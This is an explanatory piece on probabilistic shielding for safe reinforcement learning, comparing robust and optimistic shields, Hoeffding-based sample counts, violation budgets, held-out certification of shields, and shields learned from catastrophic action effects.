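*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a shield that is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. As the agent explores, a program estimates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* one uses the lower figure and allows it.

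A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would loosen it. To estimate one probability to within $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

trials. If the action's true risk is 10%, showing that it is below 20% takes about 185 trials, and about 18 of them would end badly. The robust shield blocks those trials, so the range stays wide. The optimistic shield permits them and accepts the failures.

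In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) collect the data before the agent starts learning. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates could violate the safety requirement, while shields based on ranges met it and allowed higher returns with more data.

Their shield also keeps a *violation budget* that limits total risk, whereas an ordinary threshold lets repeated small risks add up. Suppose the total allowed risk is 10% and the agent takes an action with a 6% risk of failure. If it survives, its remaining budget is $(0.10-0.06)/0.94$, or about 4.3%, so it can't take the same risk again. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, but only for the environment that supplied the data. If friction changes later, the ranges still describe the old environment.

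*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) adds a test before each shield update. The program uses one set of data to build a new shield and another to certify it, and accepts the shield only if it passes. This makes it harder for a shield to pass merely because it fits the data used to build it.

The shield in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* starts out allowing everything. Whenever an action leads to a catastrophe, the program adds the state and action to a table of blocked actions, and no agent that shares the table can repeat the mistake. This works only if situations recur exactly, the table fits in memory and the program can identify which action caused the catastrophe. A neural network could generalise to similar situations, but it might block safe actions or allow actions already known to cause catastrophes. If the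 environment changes, the shield keeps blocking actions that have become safe and allows each newly dangerous action until it causes an accident.
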